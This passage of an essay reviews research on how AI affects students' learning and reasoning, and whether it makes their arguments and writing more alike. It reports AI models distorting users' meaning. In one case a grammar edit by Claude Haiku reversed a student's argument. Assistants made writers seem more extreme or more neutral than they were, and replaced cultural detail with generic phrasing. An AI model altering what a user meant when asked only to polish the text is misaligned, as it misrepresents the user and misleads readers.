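Brookings examined such worries for school-age children around the world. Its task force began work in September 2024 and called its method a premortem, meaning it tried to foresee what could go wrong with AI in schools instead of waiting ten years for a post-mortem. It published *A new direction for students in an AI world* in January 2026.

More than 500 people from 50 countries took part in the study. In slides presenting it, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues report that they interviewed about 226 students, parents and educators, held focus groups with 71 experts and consulted 232 people. The team also reviewed existing studies and ran a Delphi panel, a structured way for experts to work towards a shared judgement, with 21 education leaders and AI specialists.

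Brookings concluded that for now the risks of AI in children's education overshadow the benefits. It identified risks to thinking, social and emotional development, trust, safety, independence and equality. The benefits it found include saved time for teachers, better access for students with disabilities, and tutoring that adapts to each student. It gave the risks more weight because they can block the benefits. For example, a student who has lost the habit of effort gets little from an excellent AI tutor, and a teacher who suspects ChatGPT wrote her students' essays will doubt what she learns from marking them.

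Smuha doesn't discuss the risk to trust, which bears directly on inquiry. According to Brookings, many teachers doubt that students' work is their own, and students increasingly wonder whether teachers write their own comments. One teacher in the study feared a cynicism in which "no one trusts anything or anyone". A class that cynical could hardly test ideas together, because its members would have no reason to take one another's arguments seriously.

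Burns and colleagues conclude that the risks of students' current AI use outweigh the benefits, because they associate the benefits with narrow educational tools and the risks with the general chatbots that most students use. The same evidence would support a more hopeful conclusion if schools moved students to narrow tools and the students didn't go back to ChatGPT at home.

Much of that evidence consists of what people told the researchers. Fortune's *Students can't reason* (2026) quotes a teacher as saying, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems." Her remark shows how worried she is, but not whether her students reasoned better in 2019. Teachers were the largest group among the people whose views of the risks Burns and colleagues charted, and they see the essays students paste from a chatbot but not the times a chatbot helps a student understand fractions at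 home. Because the study was a premortem, participants were asked first what could go wrong, which tends to produce a long list of risks.

William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, valued the Brookings report's range of perspectives but found in his review that it doesn't systematically weigh evidence by quality or type, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026). The task force concedes that rigorous long-term evidence on how AI affects students is still scarce, according to *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

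The same summary cites a study of 2.5 million fifteen-year-olds in 82 countries, which found that the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018 lowered scores in mathematics, reading and science, and weakened students' friendships and sense of belonging. The finding is a warning that a technology can harm schooling even if it wasn't designed for schools. But a phone mostly distracts students from homework, while a chatbot can do the homework or explain it, so the size of the harm from phones is a poor guide to the effects of AI.

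### Education as delivery

In a chapter of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook introduced by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), Perperidis argues that AI reduces education to the delivery of information. The danger is that this changes what people think school is for. If education means getting information into students, the best school is the one that does it fastest, and class discussion looks like a slow way to learn what a chatbot could have said at once. Dewey would have objected to this view of education, because he denied that one person can hand another a finished idea.

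Many schools worked this way long before ChatGPT. One secondary student told Brookings that school comes down to "memorize, recite, forget", and the task force traces much of the harm from AI to adding it to such schooling. Hayward (2026), in *Democracy and discernment*, criticizes universities on similar grounds, blaming neoliberalism and "endemic thoughtlessness" for leaving them poorly placed to cultivate the discerning minds that can hold power to account. Sarofian-Butin also has a low opinion of schools before AI, but he infers that AI exposed a failure it didn't cause. The pessimists fear that schools which already treated learning as delivery will be unable to respond when a machine delivers more cheaply.

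### Opposition on campus

By late 2026 the pessimistic case had a movement behind it. *Big Tech Is Turning Your Kids Into Idiots* (Higdon, 2026) cites a November *New York Times* article by Dana Goldstein, "The Anti-A.I. Campus Movement Is Growing", which reported that students and faculty are increasingly fed up with how fast AI is entering education. Higdon, himself a harsh critic, blames administrators who sign agreements with AI companies, such as those between Dartmouth and Anthropic, Barnard and Google, and the California State University system and OpenAI.

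In the June 2025 open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, Dutch academics called on their universities to stop adopting AI uncritically and to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. In May 2026 students at the University of Central Florida booed a graduation speaker who had compared AI to the industrial revolution, the Indian news site ThePrint reported. Protesters at Columbia wanted the university to stop using an AI voice to read out graduates' names and to cut its other ties with AI.

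Only some of the opponents' objections to AI concern inquiry. The Dutch academics argue that students need time and space to form their own opinions. But James Martel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told the American Association of University Professors for *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education* that most faculty dislike AI because students use it to cheat. He also fears for his profession, but AI could threaten professors' jobs without making students worse at reasoning.

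The critics also disagree about students. Smuha thinks many lack the discipline to resist "our human laziness", while the Dutch letter calls the idea that students are lazy a sales pitch by technology companies. The protests partly support the letter, since students who petition their university and argue with its president about AI are doing much of what pessimists fear students will stop doing. These protesters are probably not typical, though, since most American undergraduates use AI every week.

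## Does studying with AI strengthen or weaken students' own reasoning?

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that students can learn from a chatbot that explains things and learn little from one that does their work. They disagree about which will happen more often, and about how much students gain or lose. Researchers have tested the effect on learning by giving AI to some students and not to others, then comparing how well the two groups perform without it.

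In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies of cause and effect for Stanford University. They concluded that AI tends to be better for learning when students use it to study than when they use it to complete assignments, but that neither use helps consistently.

### How Stanford chose its studies

The Stanford group's repository of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Few of them can show that AI caused anything. Of the 868 papers that were new for the November review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which use comparison groups that were not assigned by chance. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to screen 185 of these for weaknesses, such as groups that differed at the start, and 81 passed. They then read those 81 and 16 others and kept 32. Another 20 studies from an earlier review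 in March brought the total to 52, of which 42 tested tools for students.

The repository consists mainly of preprints, so studies that appeared only in journals may be missing, and Gemini may have rejected some sound ones. "K-12" is the American term for kindergarten through high school, but most of the newer studies took place at universities, and only five of the new studies of student tools were in American schools. Walker and colleagues also say that the evidence doesn't yet show whether any gains last. A count of studies gives the same weight to a Canadian experiment with 24 programming students as to an American one with 6,997 middle school students.

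In that large American trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics practice program. Students worked more slowly, got through fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students worked in pairs with Google's Gemini for eight weeks, on goals their teachers set, and their mathematics scores rose by about 0.26 standard deviations more than those of students in ordinary lessons. Among 344 English students aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. Although all three trials used AI to support learning, the results ranged from a clear gain to a loss.

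### A mathematics trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, in which they practised problems and then sat an exam without books or AI. During practice, one group had only the textbook and their notes. Another group also had a plain chat window to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A third had a GPT-4 tutor that followed guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The exam problems matched the practice problems, and both counted towards students' grades, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

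With plain GPT-4, students scored 48 percent higher in practice than the textbook group, and with the tutor they scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group did about the same. These percentages are all relative to the textbook group's score. If that group had scored 30 out of 100 both times (a made-up figure), the averages would look like this:

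| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 44 | 25 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 68 | 30 |

The students who used plain GPT-4 learned less than those with a textbook, and the students who used the tutor learned about as much as the textbook group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think both tools had worked very well.

Bastani and colleagues think students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch". KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* describes students who often just asked for the answer, and a chatbot that got the problems right only about half the time. So students may have learned less because they copied, or because what they copied was wrong. The trial doesn't show which, since its tutor both withheld answers and had teachers' guidance to help it respond correctly. Today's far more accurate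 models should do less harm if the errors were to blame, but they could do more if the copying was, because students have less reason to check an answer that is nearly always right.

The tutor's hints removed the harm, but students who used it did no better on their own than students who had a textbook, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor.

### Trials in which AI helped

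*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a better result with an ordinary chatbot. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

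On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later it was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI had no lasting effect, a gap that large would still turn up by chance about one time in fifteen. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes estimate that plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores in Turkey by 0.19 standard deviations.

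The first result is a little less certain than it appears, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding the students who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT logs. Of the students who used it, 61 percent only asked it to explain or help, 9 percent had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. Graders rated essays by the students who had ChatGPT do the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when these students wrote on their own, the advantage was gone. This fits the Stanford conclusion well, but only about 70 students used the ChatGPT accounts they were given, so 9 percent is about six people. Those students also chose to use AI this way, and may have cared less about the topic to begin with.

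In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, classmates or anything else except a language model. On the exam, the ChatGPT group earned 56 percent of the points and the other group earned 48 percent.

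Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been alike by the end. Anand and Idan think this favoured the ChatGPT group, but it could have favoured the other group if the weakest students left. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the multiple-choice exam, and students with ChatGPT could use it to prepare that page. The exam therefore tested knowledge less strictly than the one in Turkey.

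An experiment by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback on Student Learning*, contradicts the belief, found in much of the hopeful case for AI in education, that AI should ask questions and give hints before it gives answers. The researchers had 199 American college students, recruited online and 32 years old on average, work through 13 exercises on how pictures and words combine in teaching. GPT-5 commented on each answer they submitted. Half the students immediately got the right answer with an explanation. The other half first got encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer only if they were still struggling.

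Students who got the answer at once scored 11.24 out of 20 on the final test, and those who got hints first scored 10.40. The hints felt more encouraging but took more effort, and students who got them were more likely to submit three or more attempts at an exercise. Students who often made that many attempts tended to score lower, perhaps because they were guessing. The two groups' scores differed by less than one point on a test taken minutes after the exercises, and there was no group without AI. But the result is consistent with older research, which found that students learn more from a correct answer with an explanation than from only being told whether they were right.

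The results from Cao and colleagues and from Turkey may differ because of when students could see the answers. In the online experiment by Cao and colleagues, students had to try each exercise first, while in Turkey they could ask GPT-4 for the solution before they had thought about the problem. An explained answer may teach a student who has just got something wrong but teach very little to one who never tried. The evidence for making this a rule in schools is thin. Singh and colleagues made some American graduate students write their own hints for fixing faulty code before they could see the AI's, and those students did no better on the final test than those who could ask the AI at any time.

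Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 either ordinary ChatGPT or a chatbot with added prompts about study strategies and why the subject is useful. The prompts made no significant difference to what the students learned. This result is a problem for the Brookings task force, which linked the benefits of AI to purpose-built educational tools and its risks to general chatbots.

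### Word problems before and after ChatGPT

All these trials are short, and the students know they are being observed. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in ordinary coursework, using 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program for students from fifth grade to college. Some ALEKS exercises are text that students can paste into a chatbot. Others require working with a graph, which was much harder to do with early versions of ChatGPT. If students learn less because AI does their practice for them, the loss should appear on text problems but not on graph problems.

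According to Walker and colleagues, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised after ChatGPT came out. On supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25 percent compared with graph problems. FutureEd, an education research centre at Georgetown University, adds that students got more text problems right in unsupervised practice than before. This repeats the Turkish pattern of better practice and worse results alone, in a much larger group of students whom nobody had told to use AI.

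The size of the loss is less clear. FutureEd reports that students' scores on these problems in supervised placement tests fell from about 80 percent to about 60 percent. That would be a fall of more than 60 percent in the odds of a correct answer, from 4 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. A 25 percent fall in the odds would only lower scores from 80 percent to 75. Colleges that rely on these tests would have reason to worry about a five-point loss, but a twenty-point loss would be disastrous for them.

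The comparison with graph problems rules out many other explanations. If students had got worse at mathematics after the pandemic, they should have done worse on both kinds of problem. But a decline in reading could hurt their performance on text problems more, and the records don't show which students used ChatGPT. The timing and the drop in practice time still make AI the most likely cause, and this is the best evidence so far that the loss in Turkey wasn't limited to one school.

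### Why the trials disagree

Walker and colleagues' preferred explanation is how students use AI. The best support comes from experiments that randomly steer students towards different uses, because the students don't choose their group. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, including the one in Turkey, steering students away from ready-made answers raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two it didn't. In one of these, students who got written advice on how to use AI pasted in fewer questions but did no better on the exam.

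How students used the chatbot could also explain why it did well at Middlebury. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54 percent of college students in science and engineering used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers. In Contractor and Reyes's lab, far fewer had AI do all the work. If students at home behave more like those in the surveys, the lab results overstate AI's benefits.

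The time students spend studying also matters. At Middlebury, everyone had the same 35 minutes, and the students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that at home, many students would use AI to finish sooner. In a Brazilian trial with 85 business students, those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while the others spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT students did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Among secondary students in China, Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss from AI was mostly among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as their classmates scored about the same. Time can't explain the results in Turkey, however, because all the students there attended the same sessions.

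Students also had different reasons to learn. The Middlebury students had high marks at a selective college, and each right answer on a test gave them another ticket in a cash lottery. At Texas A&M, the top tenth on the exam got an extra $150. The Turkish students were teenagers in a compulsory class where good practice scores also helped their grades, so they benefited directly from asking GPT-4 for the answer. Optimists could say the lab experiments show what AI can do for people who want to learn, though pessimists could reply that most people doing homework just want to finish it.

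Students' prior knowledge may also matter. Zuber and Gogoll argued that it's safer to hand a task to AI after mastering it than before. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better when working without it, while junior lawyers didn't. Among the 24 Canadian programming students, however, even the intermediate ones generally understood more when they had worked without ChatGPT. Anand and Idan found that skill at questioning ChatGPT and checking its replies predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

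The evidence is mixed on pessimists' fear that AI will hurt weak students most. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. In a Taiwanese trial of AI that chose the order of practice problems, beginners gained the most. Lehmann and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT in a programming course widened the gap between students with little prior knowledge and their classmates. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students.

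These explanations could all be partly right. We can't rank them from these trials, because the Turkey and Middlebury studies differed in the students' age, the subject, the model, the rewards and the test. Researchers would have to change one of these at a time, for example by giving the same teenagers the same chatbot with and without marks for practice. Until they do, the safest reading is that AI can weaken students' reasoning when they can get answers without trying, and that what it can add beyond a good textbook is still uncertain.

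### Feeling that one has learned

Students are poor judges of whether AI helps them. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the real effect was 3.9. Students who had used it guessed 3.0, so trying AI seems to have corrected the overestimate for most of them. The English teenagers preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, although they learned less with it. Cao and colleagues' students found the hints more encouraging but learned less from them.

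Christian Rojas taught one section of a course with structured use of AI and another without it. Gizmodo's *This Professor Let Half His Class Use AI. Here's What Happened* reports that students in the AI section were more engaged and confident by the end of the semester, but did no better on pencil-and-paper exams.

Smuha described a vicious circle in which students turn to chatbots because they lack confidence. The circle may also continue because chatbots make students feel that they are learning. Engagement has some value, since a student who enjoys a subject may take another course in it. But schools that judge an AI tool by asking students whether it helped will fairly often get the wrong answer.

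### Averages that mislead

When trials give conflicting results, researchers often do a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one average. Several recent meta-analyses of AI in education had very favourable results, but Sawchuk (2026) reports in the *Education Week* article *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that a new review judged them "fatally flawed".

A meta-analysis that used the Turkish trial's practice scores would record a huge benefit from plain GPT-4, while one that used its exam scores would record a loss. An average that combines studies that tested students with AI and studies that tested them without it describes neither. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant differences by subject, length of study, type of task or AI model. Either none of these matters much, or the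 pooled studies vary too much for the differences to show.

Contractor and Reyes offer a narrower and more useful average, pooled from 14 randomised experiments that all tested students without AI. They found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is evidence against the bleakest predictions, at least for the kinds of AI that researchers choose to test. But many of the experiments used tutors with built-in safeguards, while students mostly use ordinary chatbots.

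### Arguing about an open question

Most of the studies in the Stanford review measured whether students could recall facts, solve problems or write code, and some graded short essays. Smuha, like Zuber and Gogoll, was instead worried about whether students can still work out what they think about a question without a settled answer. A student could get worse at this without getting worse at algebra, or the reverse.

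Two studies in the review scored students' argumentation, with opposite results. Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 German university students spend 20 minutes researching a scientific topic with either ChatGPT or Google, then write a recommendation. The ChatGPT users found the work less taxing but reasoned and argued less well. Kao and colleagues (2025) had 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan do inquiry exercises. Some used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks Socratic questions, some got comments from classmates, and some had neither. The Study Mode students scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking.

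The difference would make sense if a chatbot that supplies material makes arguing too easy, while one that asks questions makes students do the arguing themselves. But the two studies also differ in the students' age, the task and the version of ChatGPT, and neither is large. The Taiwanese result is encouraging for Khan and Cullen, who built their tools around questions, and it is worth testing in a larger trial.

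The essay questions in Contractor and Reyes's experiment come fairly close to open questions. In one, students had to weigh the technical, economic and policy barriers to carbon capture, decide which was most critical, and support their choice with examples. A week later, writing alone, the students who had been allowed to use AI used evidence better than the others, by 0.35 standard deviations. Their essays were also better overall, by 0.24 standard deviations, though that difference could be due to chance. The July 2026 draft of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* had reported gains in style and relevance instead, so the essay results depend somewhat on how they are analysed. Still, they suggest that students who learn facts with AI's help can use them in their own arguments.

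Other studies looked at work that students did with AI at hand. OpenAI's *What students gain from ChatGPT critical thinking training* describes an experiment in which students with ChatGPT scored almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for open-ended reasoning. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and, more importantly, these scores, like the practice scores in Turkey, can't show how the students would do without it. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 55 people, mostly students, write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Afterwards, 83 percent of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote a line from their own essay, compared with 11 percent of the others. Students who can't remember what they wrote will struggle to defend it when a classmate disagrees.

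None of these studies tests the main pessimistic claim, that years of handing essays over to AI would leave students with worse judgement. The longest gap between using AI and being tested was 45 days, in the Brazilian trial, and that test was about concepts. A trial of this claim might have some classes write their essays with a chatbot for a school year and others without one. At the end, every student would argue, alone and in person, about a local dispute that none of them had studied, and someone who disagreed would question them.

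## Does AI make students' views and arguments more alike?

Every student in a class could argue better with AI's help while the class had less to discuss, because many students made the same argument. Testing students one at a time would miss this. Researchers call it homogenization when people's arguments, opinions or styles become more alike because many use the same system. It can happen even if nobody tries to steer students towards a conclusion.

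### Better essays, fewer arguments

Suppose thirty students write about whether their school should ban phones. On their own, five students choose each of six arguments, such as that phones distract or that parents need to reach their children. Now suppose they all write with the same chatbot, which usually suggests the argument about distraction. It is a good argument, and the chatbot develops it better than most students would have developed their own, so eighteen students choose it. The other twelve are spread over the remaining five arguments.

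One measure of variety is the effective number of arguments, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. At first the six arguments have equal shares, so the effective number is 1 ÷ (6 × (1/6)²) = 6. With the chatbot, one argument has a 60 percent share and the other five have 8 percent each, so the effective number falls to 1 ÷ (0.60² + 5 × 0.08²) = 1 ÷ 0.392, or about 2.6. Students still make all six arguments, but the class has about as much variety as one that splits evenly between two or three. The sum of squares is also the chance that two people drawn at random from a large group with these shares make the same argument, and it rises from 17 to 39 percent.

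Most of the essays are better than before, so no student has a reason to give up the chatbot, but classmates hear fewer arguments they hadn't thought of. Students can also make the same mistakes. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same model make the same errors. Stenbom and Garrison hope that classmates will catch a chatbot's mistakes, but that is less likely if they all asked the same chatbot.

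The measure does not capture the quality of the arguments. If two of the original six were silly, the class loses little by dropping them. A chatbot might suggest a seventh that nobody had considered. Students also converged before AI, for example when they all read the same textbook chapter.

Textbooks can make students' views and arguments more alike, but chatbots may do so more because they can also write students' paragraphs for them. A language model learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text, so its answers lean towards what is most common in that text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that training chatbots on people's ratings makes them more helpful but reduces the variety of their style. They also worry about a feedback loop in which people pick up the model's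 habits, which then become more common in what everyone writes and reads.

### What happens to essays

The first experiments suggest that AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike. In 2024 Doshi and Hauser gave some story writers plot ideas from an AI. The individual stories got better but also more alike, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays were less varied when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a language model felt more productive, but their ideas converged.

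Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, ran a newer version with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They analysed 247 online workers, who each had five minutes to write a short argumentative essay and another five to write a short creative one. One of the argumentative questions was what students should learn at school. Some people wrote alone, and others had an assistant that commented in at most 50 words and offered suggestions rather than solutions. The assistant raised the quality of the essays by a third of a point on a five-point scale. It also made the essays' main points more alike, with an average similarity of 0.748, compared with 0.735 for people writing alone, on a measure where 1 means identical.

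The difference is small, though a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. It is much smaller than the collapse in the illustration, and these similarity scores can't be converted into a number of arguments. But the workers wrote for five minutes and got only short comments, whereas a student who asks for a full draft gives the chatbot far more influence.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write a large part of their essay. These heavy users produced nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side, and they were more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. They chose how much to use AI, so some of them may have had no opinion to begin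 with. Even so, it would be hard to start a debate in a class where half the essays conclude that there is much to be said on both sides.

Abdulhai and colleagues found problems even when AI was asked only to tidy up the writing. They took essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had revised after experts commented on them. They then gave three AI models the same drafts and comments. The students had made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made large changes that all went the same way, even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's "grammar" edit said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion. The argument no longer made sense,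 and a student in a hurry might not have noticed.

Sourati and colleagues found a milder effect in an earlier comparison of 880,000 texts, which *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also summarises. AI made the style more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. The two results may differ because changing one word can reverse an argument while barely changing what a text is about. In a class discussion, which side a text argues for matters a good deal.

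### How readers see people who write with AI

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this subject, which examined what readers conclude from a text. In it, 2,939 British adults wrote about political questions such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Each person rated their agreement with a statement, listed reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the person's paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and their own.

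Writers left the AI's paragraph unchanged in 77 percent of cases, and most of the edits they did make were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and about half of the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 11,091 readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, without knowing that AI was involved. In the main study AI changed readers' impressions on all 29. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find such changes. Four of the results show how the two compare:

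| With AI, the writer or text seemed | Change in readers' ratings (0–100) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| more extreme politically | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers were more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and slightly less angry. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education category were about five times as high with AI, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high.

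AI made writers seem more alike to readers on 22 of the 29 dimensions, partly because it changed the weaker writers most. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs came across as 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those who already seemed sure of themselves gained 2.6 points. This may be the more important result for schools, because unsure students are often the most open to objections, and classmates reading their AI-assisted paragraphs would no longer know they were unsure. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers said about themselves and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate.

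Heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study ended up neutral, while Röttger's writers came across as more extreme. The results probably differ because people gave the AI different things to work with. Röttger's writers had already told it where they stood, and it argued their side more forcefully. Some of Abdulhai's asked for a whole essay, and the model left the question open. A class could therefore contain some AI essays that are too balanced and others that are too confident, with fewer students in between.

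Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect on how extreme people seemed. Warning writers that AI might make them sound more extreme made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the AI's version. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference either. The researchers then trained models to predict how readers would see a text, had the AI write several versions, and picked the one expected to distort the writer's position least. This cut the effect by 54.6 percent. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph only 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent without the change, probably because the change also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers tend to assume that people who sound confident hold stronger views, which makes it harder to reduce one impression without the other.

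In June 2026 the team tested how readers act on these impressions by giving 802 new readers 20 pence for each paragraph they read. Readers could send any of it to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive triple the amount and could return some. They sent 1.56 pence more when AI had helped write the paragraph. Among another 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs.

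Both effects were larger for paragraphs where AI changed the impression most. Where AI changed it little, AI was no more persuasive than the writer. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that distortion itself drives the effects. However, AI changes the impression most when the original is weak, so the high-distortion pairs may be those where AI had more to improve. Readers would then be responding to better writing, which isn't obviously a problem.

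All the participants were adults in the UK, they had little at stake, and the AI models dated from the first half of 2025. A student who has to read her paragraph aloud and answer questions about it might edit more carefully than someone paid to finish a survey. But the results pointed in much the same direction for all three models, so they are unlikely to be specific to one company's model.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

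When writers from different cultures use the same AI system, their writing may shift toward the more common culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. They wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, like the grey text that completes sentences in email programs.

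The AI always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions, and about the same share chose Christmas with AI as without it. The AI had a larger effect on how they wrote. One man who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with his family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with AI described lights, sweets, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit almost any festival. Similarly, one person writing without AI described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg, raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while another writing with AI described a biryani with "rich flavors and spices".

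The similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with AI. Roughly, this means a pair written with AI would be more alike than a pair written without it about 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The researchers also trained a simple program to tell which country an email's author came from. It was right 83 percent of the time without AI and 60 percent of the time with it, not far above chance. Americans' essays also became more alike, but Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse.

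Agarwal and colleagues found no significant drop in grammatical errors in the Indian essays, so grammar correction, which would have been harmless, does not seem to explain why they became more like the American ones. The Indian writers did benefit from AI, finishing 35 percent faster and using a vocabulary that became as varied as the Americans'.

The experiment was small, and the participants were paid by the task, so they had good reason to accept suggestions that were just good enough. Indian writers used AI text for about half of each essay. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But students see the same kind of inline suggestion in word processors and browsers, where they can't tell the AI about themselves first, as they could with a chatbot. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) raises the general concern that AI may pull everyone's language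 towards the patterns of particular groups. If it does, classmates from different countries would learn less from each other.

### People who would not otherwise get a hearing

The same results look different to someone who writes English badly. Readers judge people by their prose, often unfairly. The girl from Honduras may argue about immigration as well as anyone, yet her classmates may stop listening at the second grammatical mistake. Röttger and colleagues found that AI helped the weakest writers most and made people far more likely to pass for native speakers. That help can get classmates to consider the argument of a student whose opinions people usually discount. Many of the writers in that study also said the AI had put their opinion better than they could. Some people know what they think but lack the words for it, and they lose little of their individuality when AI supplies the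 words.

This is a strong argument, and it weighs against any simple rule that students must write everything themselves. If students who used to say nothing now take part, the range of views could widen while writing styles become more alike. None of the experiments so far would detect this effect, because they compare people who all wrote something.

When AI edits a student's wording, it sometimes changes the meaning too. It reversed an argument while correcting grammar, and it replaced cows and earthen lamps with happiness and warmth. Students with weak English are the least likely to notice, since they would have to catch the change in a language they read less well. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Picton and colleagues, who found that students who struggle with writing are more likely to adopt AI's text wholesale, while those who already enjoyed writing tend to add their own thinking.

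*Want to Resist AI?* (Aull, 2026) proposes changing how readers judge student writing. Aull argues that colleges say they value students' voices but are biased against most varieties of written English, and that they have needed to change this for 150 years. Students would have less reason to smooth their prose with AI if teachers stopped marking them down for sounding like themselves. She is probably right about teachers, who can quickly change how they mark. Employers and admissions officers will take longer, and in the meantime students who refuse help from AI will be at a disadvantage.

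In *Students noticing their AI‑smoothed writing sounds strong*, a researcher who followed a group of college science students for two years reports many complaints that an AI draft is strong but "does not sound like me". The fluent style gave some students new opportunities, but to others using it felt like erasing themselves.

### Do students sound alike in seminars?

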